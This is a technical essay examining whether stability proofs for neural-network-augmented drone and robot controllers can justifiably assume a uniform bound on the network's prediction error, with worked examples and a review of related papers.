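# Can the prediction error of a learned disturbance model be assumed bounded on unseen inputs?

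## The role of the error bound in a stability proof

A stability proof is a mathematical argument that a machine under automatic control will return to its intended motion when something pushes it off course, and will then stay near it. The argument starts from equations of motion, which for a drone or a robot arm always leave out some forces. Some controllers compensate with a neural network, which engineers train on recordings of the machine in motion to predict the missing force. The controller then pushes back by the predicted amount. The stability proofs for these controllers are based on the assumption that the network's prediction error never exceeds some fixed bound anywhere the machine may go. The recordings can only show that the predictions were good under the conditions recorded. Anyone who has to certify such a machine, or review its certification, must decide what justifies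 assuming that the bound also holds elsewhere.

Landing a small drone is a useful example because the missing force is easy to picture. Near the ground, the air that the rotors push down bounces back and lifts the drone, which engineers call the ground effect. According to Caltech, drones with conventional flight controllers often get stuck 10 to 15 centimetres up and drop the rest of the way when the power goes off. A group there built a controller to fix this and presented the work at a robotics conference in May 2019. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) describes the controller and proves a stability theorem for it.

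### The missing force and its cancellation

The nominal physical model is the part that an engineer can write down and check on a bench. For the drone's position it is Newton's second law with two forces in it, gravity and the thrust of the rotors. Shi and colleagues measured the mass, the rotor diameter and the air density, and took the constant that links thrust to squared motor speed from a bench test. Whatever else acts on the drone goes into one extra term, the disturbance d:

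m v′ = m g + F + d

Here m is the mass, v the velocity, g gravity and F the thrust that the nominal model predicts. The prime marks a rate of change in time. The disturbance is a remainder, and the group computed it as one, by subtracting the modelled forces from mass times acceleration in the flight recordings. So d contains the ground effect and air drag, but also every mistake in the nominal model. One such mistake is the thrust constant, which the group held at its value for 2,000 revolutions per minute although the real one varies with propeller speed. (There is a disturbing torque as well. Shi and colleagues take it to be limited during landing and take-off, and leave it to the separate controller that holds the drone's attitude.)

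A learned disturbance model is a function, here a neural network, that engineers fit to such remainders to predict d from the drone's state and control input. The network takes height, velocity, attitude and motor commands as inputs and outputs a force with three components. Its training data came from a pilot flying the drone by hand. The prediction error at a given input is ε = d − h, where d is the true disturbance and h is the network's prediction.

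Now the control law. Let r be the drone's position minus the desired position. The controller works on a mixture of r and its rate of change,

s = r′ + Λ r

where Λ is a matrix of gains, positive numbers that the designer chooses. Whenever s is zero, r shrinks exponentially, so it is enough to drive s to zero. To do that, the controller asks the rotors for the force

F = m w′ − K s − m g − h

in which K is another matrix of gains and w is the desired velocity minus Λ r. Reading from the left, the force supplies the acceleration that the path calls for, pushes against s, holds up the weight and takes away the predicted disturbance. Put this into the equation of motion and nearly everything drops out:

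m s′ + K s = d − h = ε

Gravity and the desired path no longer appear in the equation. Only the prediction error still pushes the drone away from its path, and the rest of the proof is about how far it can push the drone.

### A limit on how steeply the network can change

A network that fits its data well can still change its output abruptly between nearby inputs, which is a problem inside a feedback loop. Shi and colleagues therefore limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3.

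The Lipschitz constant of a network of this kind is at most the product of the largest singular values of its weight matrices, and this product is easy to compute. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which stretches a vector by at most a factor of its largest singular value. The ReLU function between the matrices replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the distance between two inputs.

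Spectral normalization applies this during training. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies the result by γ^(1/(L+1)), where γ is the constant the designer wants for the whole network and L+1 is the number of weight matrices. Each matrix's largest singular value is then γ^(1/(L+1)), so the product of these values is γ. The Neural Lander's network has four hidden layers, so it has five weight matrices. If the designer picked γ = 32 (an invented figure), each matrix would have a largest singular value of 2, since 2⁵ = 32.

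Such a cap is also relevant to adversarial inputs, which someone finds by deliberately searching for inputs that cause a model to make large errors. These inputs are often very close to ordinary ones.

### From prediction error to tracking error

Nothing so far limits the size of ε. The paper's Assumption 3 states that the learning error over compact sets (closed and of finite extent) of states and control inputs "is upper bounded" by a number ε_m, the smallest number that the size of ε never exceeds on those sets. This is a uniform error bound, meaning that one number applies to the whole stated region, rather than an average over flights or a figure for one particular height and speed.

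The proof follows a single quantity, V = ½ m |s|², which looks like kinetic energy and is zero only when s is zero. Control theorists call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. If it falls wherever it is not zero, the system has to be heading for the place where it is zero. Differentiate V, put in the equation m s′ + K s = ε, and the result is

V′ ≤ −λ_min(K) |s|² + ε_m |s|

where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K, which is to say the gain in the weakest direction. The negative term grows with the square of |s| and the positive term only in proportion to |s|. So V falls whenever |s| is larger than ε_m / λ_min(K). Closer in than that, a prediction error of the permitted size can push s outwards again, and the argument gives no further progress.

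The real controller has a complication. The network's prediction depends on the motor commands, while the motor commands depend on the prediction, because the controller subtracts it. Shi and colleagues break the circle by giving the network the command from the previous time step. The controller thus cancels a slightly stale prediction. They assume that the command changes by at most ρ|s| from one step to the next, for some small ρ. If L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant, the stale prediction differs from the current one by at most L_a ρ |s|, and this comes off the gain: λ_min(K) becomes λ_min(K) − L_a ρ, which must stay positive. The variable s then settles within ε_m / (λ_min(K) − L_a ρ). Since r′ = −Λ r + s, the position error settles in turn within

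|r| ≤ ε_m / (λ_min(Λ) · (λ_min(K) − L_a ρ))

The drone converges exponentially to the error ball, which is the region of this radius around the desired trajectory. The radius is proportional to the uniform error bound. The paper writes the formula for the radius with an equals sign, but the proof only gives an upper limit, so a drone may well settle closer to the trajectory.

The assumption about ρ is a little stronger than the argument for it supports. Shi and colleagues justify it by update rates, because the position controller runs about ten times a second, the attitude controller more than a hundred times and the motor control more than five thousand. Even at these rates, the command could change by a small constant c at each step when s is zero. Allowing for this would add L_a c to ε_m in the numerator, which is a modest correction but requires measuring c.

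### What the Lipschitz constant contributes

Spectral normalization secures only part of the guarantee, though a reader of the paper could easily believe it secures all of it. L_a enters in two places.

L_a matters in two places. The first is the circular dependence between command and prediction. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the drone's state held fixed, repeatedly computing the command from the previous one converges to the only command that solves the control equation, provided that L_a times a constant of the drone is less than 1. (The constant is the largest singular value of the matrix that converts thrust and torques into motor commands.) Each repetition then multiplies the remaining gap by at most this product, so a product of 0.3 would leave less than 3 per cent of the gap after three repetitions. If the product is above 1, the proof does not guarantee that the commands converge,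 and they could swing further apart at each step. The second place is the delay term L_a ρ, where a small L_a keeps the prediction based on the previous command close to the one based on the current command.

Both uses concern how much the network's output changes with its input, not how close that output is to the true force. A network that outputs zero for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the commands converge at once, the delay adds no error, and the theorem applies in full. Its prediction error is still the whole disturbance. Shi and colleagues flew this case as their baseline, using the same control law with the prediction set to zero. The theorem therefore covers the baseline too, with ε_m equal to the largest disturbance in the region. A trained network improves the guarantee only by reducing ε_m, which the proof takes as given.

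### The size of the ball

Shi and colleagues state the theorem in symbols and give no value in newtons for ε_m, so the values in this example are invented. If λ_min(K) = 5 newton-seconds per metre, L_a ρ = 1 newton-second per metre and λ_min(Λ) = 2 per second, the denominator is 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 newtons per metre. If the prediction error never exceeds 0.4 newtons, the radius of the ball is 0.4 / 8 = 0.05 metres, or 5 centimetres. If the error can reach 2 newtons somewhere in the region, the radius is 25 centimetres.

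The drone has a mass of 1.47 kilograms and so weighs about 14.4 newtons. The two error bounds are roughly 3 and 14 per cent of that weight. A certified position error of at most 5 centimetres would be good enough for landing on a pad. A certified limit of 25 centimetres allows the drone to be a hand's breadth or more below the ground when it should be touching it, which in practice means a hard landing. The controller is the same in both cases, including its gains, the network and the network's Lipschitz constant.

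A designer can shrink the ball by raising the gains instead. Doubling λ_min(K) to 10 reduces the 25 centimetres to about 11. But the theorem leaves out motor lag and sensor noise, and high gains make the effects of both worse, so a designer can't raise them very far on a real machine.

The example also shows that a safety argument needs a numerical value for ε_m, not just the assumption that the error is bounded. If the true disturbance and the network's output are both continuous functions of the listed inputs, their difference has a finite maximum on any compact region. That is enough to grant Assumption 3, but the assumption then guarantees only that the drone settles in a ball of some finite radius, which may be wider than the room.

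### What the flights showed

Shi and colleagues tested the controller by commanding the drone to rise to one metre and come back down, and averaged the results over ten flights. With the baseline controller, the drone ended with a height error of 0.13 metres because the air cushion beneath it held it up. Adding the network reduced the height error to about zero and cut sideways drift by as much as 90 per cent. A linear model in place of the deep network reduced the height error, but the drone still did not reach the ground.

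In a harder test, the drone flew ten-second elliptical laps that passed partly over a table, so the ground effect started and stopped at the table's edge. For this test, the group collected new data near the table and trained a new network with horizontal position among its inputs. The height error fell from 0.153 to 0.027 metres.

Without spectral normalization, the network could produce unexpected controller outputs that led to a crash. Shi and colleagues took this as a sign that the normalization is necessary. It may be, but the cause can't be determined from the crash alone. The command iteration may have failed to converge, or the unconstrained network may have predicted a very inaccurate force for an input outside its training data.

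The successful flights provide some information about ε, because a drone's steady offset while hovering measures the prediction error at that location. When the drone hovers motionless at an offset r, s equals Λ r, and the closed-loop equation gives a prediction error of K Λ r. With the invented gains above, in every direction, an offset of 13 centimetres would mean an uncancelled force of 1.3 newtons, and an offset near zero would mean a force error near zero. The offset does not show how large the error is at heights or speeds the drone did not visit, which the maximum ε_m also covers.

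*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026), from a second laboratory, later tested the same kind of cancellation in flight, including in conditions absent from the network's training data. The network learned from ordinary landings over flat ground. Like the Neural Lander, it reduced the height error in further landings of that kind, from an average of 10.95 centimetres to 2.49. With a sloping board near the landing zone, the error was 3.74 centimetres and the drone oscillated much more. In fast figures of eight close to the ground, the typical height error was 5.47 centimetres with the network's cancellation and 4.08 without any network. The most likely explanation is that the force predicted in fast flight was, on balance, further from the truth than a prediction of zero would have been. A guarantee that took ε_m from the landing data would not have covered that flight.

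Zhang and colleagues also varied the Lipschitz limit, using their own controller, which adds a correction computed during flight. In ordinary landings, the average error was 2.73 centimetres with a limit of 0.2, 0.37 with a limit of 1, and 1.43 with a limit of 2. Beside the slope, the best limit was 0.5. In the Neural Lander's formula, a tighter limit increases the denominator by lowering L_a, but past some point it also increases the numerator, because the network's output can't vary enough with its input to match the force.

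### The same premise elsewhere

*Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same group, also relies on the bounded-error premise. It proves a similar theorem in which the radius of the ball is a constant times the largest prediction error on a compact set. The algorithm needs a value for that error to decide which trajectories are safe to fly, and it uses a multiple of the learned model's uncertainty estimate in place of the true maximum. Liu, Shi and colleagues state that this works with high probability if the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution and the true function comes from that same distribution, so the guarantee then depends on a premise about the distribution instead.

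Two years later, Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021) wrote in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* that a bound on the learning error "has become a common assumption" in the field. Their tutorial shows how the effect of this error depends on whether the controlled system is contracting, meaning that neighbouring trajectories draw together exponentially. If it is, the tracking error levels off at a value proportional to the learning error (plus any outside disturbance). Without contraction, even a small bounded learning error gives a tracking bound that grows exponentially with time. A stability proof of this sort limits the effect of the learning error on the system, but it assumes a bound on the size of that error.

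Newer drone controllers use variations of the same methods. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) retains spectral normalization and lets the controller re-weight the network's outputs in flight as the wind changes. This helps with any disturbance that some weighting of those outputs can reproduce, but the rest remains as prediction error. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) adds a spectral-norm penalty to the training objective, which discourages a large Lipschitz constant without capping it. The theorem in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) assumes an error bound on a compact set that contains the controlled drone's trajectories, but those trajectories depend on the size of the error.

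Zhang and colleagues come closest to avoiding the assumption that the prediction error is bounded. Their in-flight correction estimates whatever force the network has missed, and their proof does not use the error bound ε_m. Instead, it assumes that the true disturbance changes no faster than a fixed rate. This is also an assumption about the air under the drone, and a finite set of flights cannot check it everywhere.

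*Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026) also assumes a bounded residual in its theorem, but states the theorem's scope most openly. It says that the theorem does not establish stability for the attitude control or for the controller as it runs in discrete time steps. It adds that Gaussian sensor noise is unbounded, so a theorem that assumes bounded residuals gives no guarantee about random noise.

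In *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, El Mabsout (2025) calls the bound on the prediction error "the strongest one" of the Neural Lander's assumptions. The bound requires the network to be accurate at points outside its training set, which El Mabsout considers doubtful because adversarial examples are so common in neural networks. El Mabsout says further study is needed to determine whether limiting the Lipschitz constant makes the assumption fair.

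Shi and colleagues support Assumption 3 with a short appeal to the literature on how well networks generalize to data much like their training data. Under the theorem, the drone settles within the ball if the prediction error stays below ε_m throughout the region. The theorem therefore assumes accuracy on unseen inputs, and the paper's conclusion is wrong to claim that the stability guarantee "also implies generalization to unseen domains". The algebra that follows from this assumption is sound and easy to check, but the assumption itself still needs evidence.

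## Stating the bound: region, inputs and size

The claim that the prediction error is bounded has to be precise enough for a measurement to contradict it before anyone can look for evidence. "The error is bounded" may mean that some finite bound exists, that its value is known, or that the value is small enough for the task. Each of these claims needs its own support.

### Existence without a number

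If the true disturbance and the network's output are both continuous over a closed and bounded region, the error has a maximum ε_m there, but continuity alone doesn't determine how large it is. Suppose a network matches every recording perfectly, and two neighbouring recorded heights are 2 centimetres apart. The true force could still differ from the network's output, only between those heights, by a tent-shaped bump that is zero at both and rises to A newtons in the middle. This force is continuous and agrees with all the recordings whatever A is, so the largest error could be 0.4 newtons or 400. To rule out 400, the engineer needs another fact, such as a limit on how steeply the force can change with height.

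Lakshmi Priya P. K. and Schwung (2026), in *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian*, prove that a learned controller keeps its tracking error bounded. The proof uses finite constants for the modelling errors. They infer that these constants exist from continuity and from the ability of large networks to fit any continuous function, but give no values for them. They then simulate an electric motor under this controller, find that the leftover error term never exceeds about 1.04 in the simulated runs, and conclude that the results verify the theorem's assumptions. But the largest error in those runs is only a lower limit on the largest error in the region.

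The figure of 1.04 is still useful because an engineer can use it to estimate how far the motor speed might stay from its target. With the gains in that simulation, and ignoring the controller's integral correction, an error term of at most 1.04 can hold the speed off target by at most 1.04 / 15, or about 0.07, once the initial transient has died away. The target speed is 1, so the engineer can judge whether an error of about 7 per cent is acceptable. However, the simulation gives no reason to expect the bound of 1.04 to hold on other trajectories.

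### What the universal approximation theorem leaves open

The universal approximation theorem is the usual reason for expecting a network's error to be small as well as finite. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some sufficiently large network stays within the tolerance at every point of the region. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and that whether training can find it is a separate question. An optimizer sets a trained network's weights by reducing the average error at finitely many points, and the theorem does not guarantee that those weights meet the tolerance throughout the region.

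The largest error can be far greater than the average error, even in one dimension. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 evenly distributed samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, almost 70 times the average.

They also prove that no training method can avoid the problem in general. Suppose the unknown function is itself a network with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, so a perfect fit exists. Any method that guarantees an error below 1/1024 everywhere, for all such functions, needs more samples than there are atoms in the universe. This holds even if the method chooses each sample point based on the earlier ones. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) is about the same gap between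 the accuracy a network could have and the accuracy anyone can achieve from samples.

This result covers the worst function in a very large class, and the function that describes the air under a drone is probably much easier to learn. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who knows more about the function and builds that knowledge into the method may need far fewer samples. But that knowledge has to come from a source other than the network's architecture.

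The theorem is more useful when the designer can compute the target. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) describes a network that imitates a controller defined as the solution of a known optimization problem. The designer can compare the network with that controller at as many states as they like, but can learn the true disturbance at a new state only by flying the vehicle there.

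### What can break even existence

The continuity argument treats the disturbance as a function of the network's inputs, but real forces also depend on other things. In the Neural Lander's flights past a table, for example, the first network received height but not horizontal position. Suppose that at one height the air pushes with 2 newtons over the table and 0 newtons beside it (invented figures). A network without horizontal position receives the same inputs in both places, so it makes the same prediction, which must be wrong by at least 1 newton in one of them. Adding horizontal position to the inputs can fix this, but more training can't.

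Wind is another hidden input, and so is battery voltage if the network receives commanded motor speeds that a weak battery can't deliver. Shi and colleagues point out that most practical flight near the ground involves unsteady flow, in which the force also depends partly on how the air was moving a moment earlier.

The largest error must therefore be a maximum over the hidden conditions as well as the inputs, and it is finite only if those conditions have limits. Drag grows with wind speed, so no single bound covers every wind speed. The drone's own recordings cannot always supply a wind limit. *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2026) keeps the unknown disturbance as a separate term and notes that state data generally do not determine it uniquely. The limit has to come from an anemometer or an operating rule.

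Ground contact makes the disturbance discontinuous. If a 1.47-kilogram drone touches down at 0.5 metres per second and stops within 5 milliseconds, the average stopping force is 147 newtons, about ten times its weight. On idealized, perfectly rigid ground, the drone stops instantly and the force has no finite bound. The simplest remedy is to end the operating region just above the floor and justify the touchdown separately.

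Errors in the training labels can't make the true error infinite, but they change what the engineer is measuring. Each label is a disturbance computed from a recording, using an acceleration measured from the difference between successive velocity readings. If readings 0.01 seconds apart may each be off by 1 centimetre per second, the acceleration may be off by 2 metres per second squared, and the label for this drone by 2.9 newtons. Smoothing reduces the noise but also blurs real changes. A wrong thrust constant doesn't cause this problem as long as the controller uses the same constant, because the disturbance is defined as whatever the nominal model leaves out.

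If y is the label, the triangle inequality gives

|d − h| ≤ |y − h| + |y − d|

If a prediction differs from its label by 0.3 newtons, and the label is known to be within 0.1 newtons of the true value, the prediction error at that input is at most 0.4 newtons. If the label noise is Gaussian, it has no upper limit, so even this bound holds only with some probability.

### The circular argument and how to close it

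The stability proof uses the error bound to show that the drone stays near its path, but the bound holds only while the drone is inside the operating region. Shi and colleagues assume a bounded error on compact sets of states and commands, and their proof does not show that the drone remains in those sets.

Suppose, in one dimension, that the error is at most 0.4 newtons on the desired path, where most of the recordings are, and that this limit rises by a newtons per metre of distance from the path. Inside a tube of radius r around the path, the error is then at most 0.4 + a r. With the invented gains of the landing example, each newton of error allows 0.125 metres of deviation, so the tracking radius is 0.125 × (0.4 + a r). The missing condition is that this radius is no larger than r, which keeps the system inside the tube where the error limit was assumed.

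With a = 4 newtons per metre and a tube of 0.10 metres, the error inside the tube is at most 0.8 newtons. An error of that size can cause a deviation of at most 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10 metres. A drone that starts inside the tube would have to reach the edge before leaving, and until then the error is at most 0.8 newtons. The deviation therefore can't exceed 0.10 metres, so the drone never leaves the tube.

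With a = 10, the same tube allows an error of 1.4 newtons and a tracking radius of 17.5 centimetres. Widening the tube to 17.5 centimetres raises the tracking radius to 27 centimetres. Widening it further doesn't help, because a tube of radius r metres gives a tracking radius of 0.05 + 1.25 r, which is always larger than r. The drone may still fly well, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it stays inside the tube.

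A tube works only if a is below 8, the reciprocal of 0.125. The smallest such tube has a radius of 0.05 / (1 − 0.125a) metres. At a = 7 this is already 40 centimetres, which is too wide to be useful for landing. The tube must also fit inside the region for which there is evidence. If the recordings support the error formula only out to 8 centimetres from the path, they can't justify a tube with a radius of 10 centimetres.

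Tsukamoto and colleagues give the general form of this check. They assume the learning error is at most a constant plus a slope times the distance between the actual and desired trajectories. Trajectories must then converge at a rate greater than the slope times a factor that depends on the distance metric used in the proof. In the example, the factor is 1 and the rate corresponds to 8, so the radius is again 0.4 / (8 − 4) = 0.10 metres. Their result also applies only within the compact set on which the error condition holds.

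### The treatment in neural adaptive control

In neural adaptive control, the controller keeps adjusting the network's weights while the machine runs. Papers in this field often address the circularity explicitly. *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023) starts with a ball of states in which the network approximation holds. The reference motion stays within a smaller ball, and the difference between the two radii is the margin for tracking error. The paper argues that an error that starts inside this margin can't grow beyond it. For a drone whose region extends to 1.5 metres and whose path peaks at 1.4, the margin would be 10 centimetres.

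The Lyapunov function in such proofs also includes the weight errors, so it can fall while the tracking error grows. *Memory Augmented Neural Network Adaptive Controllers* (2019) accounts for this by starting the weight errors well inside their limit and making the gain large enough to keep the whole excursion, including any overshoot, strictly inside the valid region. In *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation* (2025), the set that contains the state has a radius equal to the initial tracking error plus a constant, so a larger initial error requires a larger region. For systems with random disturbances, *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) proves only that the state stays inside the region with a certain probability.

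All of this is harder when the size of the error is unknown. *LyLA-Therm* (Akbari, Patil and Dixon, 2025) bounds the error by an unknown constant, as is usual in the field. A proof can then show that a large enough gain exists, but an engineer can't check whether the installed gain is large enough. Even the conclusion that the system is stable can depend on the bound's value. *Control for a class of nonlinear systems with a time-varying structure* notes that a logically consistent proof needs some knowledge of the bound beforehand, to ensure that the region is large enough.

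These proofs also bound a smaller error than the one that matters for a drone with fixed weights. Akbari and colleagues bound the error that would remain with the best possible weights, and rely on adaptation to handle the difference between those weights and the current ones. A network that no longer learns in flight has no such correction, so its bound must also include the error caused by training not finding the best weights.

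### How papers word the assumption

*Guaranteed Nonlinear Tracking in the Presence of DNN-Learned Dynamics With Contraction Metrics* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the most demanding requirement, known constants that bound the size and steepness of the disturbance on a compact set. The paper says this does not assume that the state stays in that set, which it proves separately. *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (He, Choudhary and Shi, 2024) assumes that the disturbance and the error of the best weights are "uniformly bounded", and describes this assumption as common in existing work.

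| Work | What the assumption limits | Value | Staying in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2018 | Prediction error on compact sets of states and commands | None | No proof |
| Tsukamoto and colleagues, 2021 | Learning error on a compact set: a constant plus a slope times distance | Symbols only | A condition of the result |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2021 | Size and steepness of the disturbance on a compact set | Known constants | Separate proof |
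| He and colleagues, 2024 | Disturbance and error of the best weights | None | No region |
| Akbari and colleagues, 2025 | Error of the best weights on a compact set | Unknown constant | Condition on gain and starting state |
| Lakshmi Priya P. K. and Schwung, 2026 | Modelling errors on a compact domain | None in the theorem | Assumption |

The 2024 assumption looks simpler because it specifies no region, but it is stronger for the same reason. Drag grows with speed, so a disturbance can be uniformly bounded only if the speed is bounded. He and colleagues then derive bounded speed from the bounded disturbance, which is the same circular reasoning in a less obvious form.

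*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) assumes that a suitable region exists for its six-jointed robot arm, because constructing one is intractable. It calls the resulting guarantees conditional.

Designers can make some of these assumptions true by construction. To keep the network's output bounded, He and colleagues suggest clipping it, and Zhang and colleagues limit how far the control input may change from one step to the next. Neither measure limits the actual disturbance from the air. If physics caps that disturbance at 3 newtons and the designer clips the prediction at 3 newtons, the error can't exceed 6 newtons. This bound is valid, but in the landing example it gives a ball with a radius of 75 centimetres, twice what the theorem gives with no network.

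### A template for the complete statement

A usable statement of the bound gives limits for everything the error depends on. Shi and colleagues recorded heights from 0.05 to 1.50 metres and vertical speeds of up to 1 metre per second in either direction, but they don't give numerical limits for the compact sets in their assumption, so a reader can't tell whether it covers a descent at 1.5 metres per second. In the template below, the heights and speeds come from those recordings and the other figures are invented.

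| Part of the statement | Example for a landing drone |
|---|---|
| Error | Length of the vector "true force minus predicted force", in newtons |
| What stays fixed | Network weights, nominal mass and thrust constant, controller gains |
| Limits on the network's inputs | Height 0.05 to 1.50 m; vertical speed −1 to 1 m/s; tilt up to 10 degrees; a stated range of motor commands |
| Limits on hidden conditions | Wind below 2 m/s; battery above a stated voltage; flat floor; no other aircraft within 3 m |
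| Exclusions | Ground contact |
| Size of the bound | 0.4 N on the path (including 0.1 N for label error), plus 4 N per metre away from it |
| Start and closure | Start within 0.10 m of the path; error in the tube at most 0.8 N; 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10 m |
| What the task allows | 0.12 m on the pad, hence an error of up to 0.96 N |
| Evidence | A source for every number above |

The claim covers every combination of inputs and conditions within these limits, including combinations that have not occurred in any flight. A single true error above the stated size within the limits refutes the claim. A larger error in a wind of 4 metres per second does not refute it, because that wind is outside the limits, but the operator then needs a way to keep the drone on the ground when the wind is that strong.

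## What training error and test error establish

Every number in such a statement needs evidence, and the first evidence available is usually the network's error on flight recordings. Training error is the average error on the recordings that the optimizer used to set the weights. Test error, or held-out error, is the average error on recordings that the engineer kept out of training.

Low training error is weak evidence of accuracy on unseen inputs, because a large network can fit almost any data, even data with no pattern to learn. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained an image classifier on pictures with random labels, and it reached zero training error. The network cannot predict random labels on new pictures, so with ten classes it would get about 90 per cent of them wrong.

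Test error is better evidence than training error. If the test inputs are independent samples from the distribution of inputs that the drone will meet in use, test error estimates the average error in use, and the estimate improves with more samples. But the uniform error bound limits the largest error, not the average. It is also hard to get independent samples from the right distribution using flight data.

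### How an average hides a large error

Suppose a network predicts the disturbance perfectly except on a small set of inputs, where it is wrong by 10 newtons, and the drone encounters those inputs with probability one in a million. The mean squared error is 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴, so the root-mean-square error is 0.01 newtons. This is far below the 0.4-newton bound in the landing example, but any uniform bound on this network's error must be at least 10 newtons.

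A test with 35,000 independent inputs would probably miss the problem. There is a 97 per cent chance that none of them falls in the bad set, and the measured test error is then exactly zero. But a controller that uses the network 100 times a second would receive an input from the bad set once every 10,000 seconds on average, or a little less than three hours of flying.

An average error limits how often large errors can occur, but not how large they can be. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the root-mean-square error is r, the share of inputs with an error of at least t is at most (r/t)². A root-mean-square error of 0.1 newtons means that at most one input in 16 has an error of 0.4 newtons or more.

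*Learning Aerodynamics for the Control of Flying Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports both an average error and a limit on single-sample error for a network that predicts air forces on a robot's body. On held-out simulations, the average error measure is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. For single samples of the head's drag area, the paper states that the error is at most 20 per cent of the maximum value. A stability proof needs this second kind of figure. The two figures may be on different scales, so their ratio may be meaningless.

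A small average error also takes far fewer samples to achieve than a small error at every input. Berner and colleagues showed that accuracy at every input requires an infeasible number of samples, which grows exponentially with the number of input variables. For a small average error on the same class of functions, the number of samples need only grow polynomially. A network can therefore do very well on its test set after training on too little data to guarantee a uniform bound.

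### Counting violations

An engineer can come closer to establishing a bound, such as 0.4 newtons, by testing the network at n independent inputs and counting violations, where the true error exceeds the bound. If a violation has probability p, the chance of finding none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1 per cent, this chance is just under 5 per cent. So if there are no violations in 3,000 tests, the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1 per cent. For other large values of n, the limit with no violations is about 3/n.

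At 100 predictions a second, a violation rate of 0.1 per cent is one violation every ten seconds. To support a rate below one an hour, or one in 360,000 predictions, the engineer would need about 1.08 million independent tests without a violation. A single violation among the original 3,000 tests would refute the uniform bound and raise the upper limit on the rate to about 0.16 per cent.

The harm from a violation depends on how long it lasts. With the invented gains of the landing example and a mass of 1.47 kilograms, a 10-newton error lasting a hundredth of a second pushes the drone about 1 centimetre off its path. The same error lasting a full second leaves it about 70 centimetres off. At 100 predictions a second, a violation rate of 0.1 per cent could mean one bad prediction every ten seconds or a hundred in a row every 1,000 seconds. The second pattern is more likely in flight because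 a drone that enters a badly predicted condition tends to stay in it for a while.

### Why samples from one flight are not independent

Neighbouring samples in a recording carry much the same information. At 100 samples a second, a drone flying at 1 metre per second moves 1 centimetre between samples, and its speed, tilt and motor commands hardly change. *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (Busetto, Cereda and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that predicts no change. The paper describes this baseline as a meaningful standard for learned models to beat over short horizons, because high-rate flight data are strongly correlated in time.

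Suppose that prediction errors two seconds apart are unrelated (an invented figure). A 350-second flight then has 35,000 rows but only about 175 independent tests. If no row violates the bound, an engineer who treats every row as independent will claim a violation rate below 0.009 per cent. With 175 independent tests, the engineer can only claim a rate below 1.7 per cent.

Some conditions, such as the airframe, the propellers and the calibration of the cameras that track the drone, stay the same throughout a flight. Even a long flight therefore provides only one sample for a question about worn propellers. Basic conformal prediction, which turns held-out errors into a bound with a stated probability, has the same problem.

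Engineers often cut recordings into short windows and assign the windows at random to training and testing, so correlated windows from the same flight end up in both sets. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, measured how much this lowers the test error. The recordings came from a public collection of flights by a 27-gram quadrotor, described in *NanoBench* (Ullah and Baca, 2026).

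Shulman set aside 26 complete recordings for evaluation and trained two versions of a network. The clean version learned from 16,000 windows from other recordings. For the contaminated version, Shulman replaced 4,000 of those windows with windows from the evaluation recordings. Both versions used the same separate recordings to decide when to stop training. Shulman trained each version with 20 random seeds and compared their predictions from the same 1,300 starting points, given the recorded motor commands.

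The typical position error one second ahead was 0.299 metres for the clean version and 0.262 metres for the contaminated one, so contamination made the network look 12.1 per cent better. But the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 7.35 centimetres better to 0.11 centimetres worse. Before the experiment, Shulman committed to calling the result positive only if the improvement was at least 10 per cent and the whole interval was on one side of zero. The interval includes zero, so the main result is negative.

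Contamination probably lowers the test error, and the secondary results all point that way. The first network's error was 17.8 per cent lower at half a second and 10.4 per cent lower at two seconds, and both intervals exclude zero. A second network, which received position relative to the target instead of in room coordinates, had an error about 16 per cent lower at all three horizons. The size of the effect is still unclear, because the first network's interval for the reduction at one second runs from zero to about a quarter.

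Differences between recordings account for 95.9 per cent of the variance of the estimated effect, and differences between random seeds for 1.1 per cent. More recordings would therefore narrow the interval, but thousands more training runs would hardly change it. The contamination was severe, since about 90 per cent of the added windows lay inside the stretches of flight used for the test. A typical random split may understate the error by less.

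Even the clean version was tested only on new flights of familiar kinds. Twelve of the 26 evaluation recordings follow a trefoil path, and the training data could include other flights along the same path. To measure the error on new manoeuvres, an engineer has to hold out a whole type of manoeuvre from training, as Busetto and colleagues do with one of their four trajectories.

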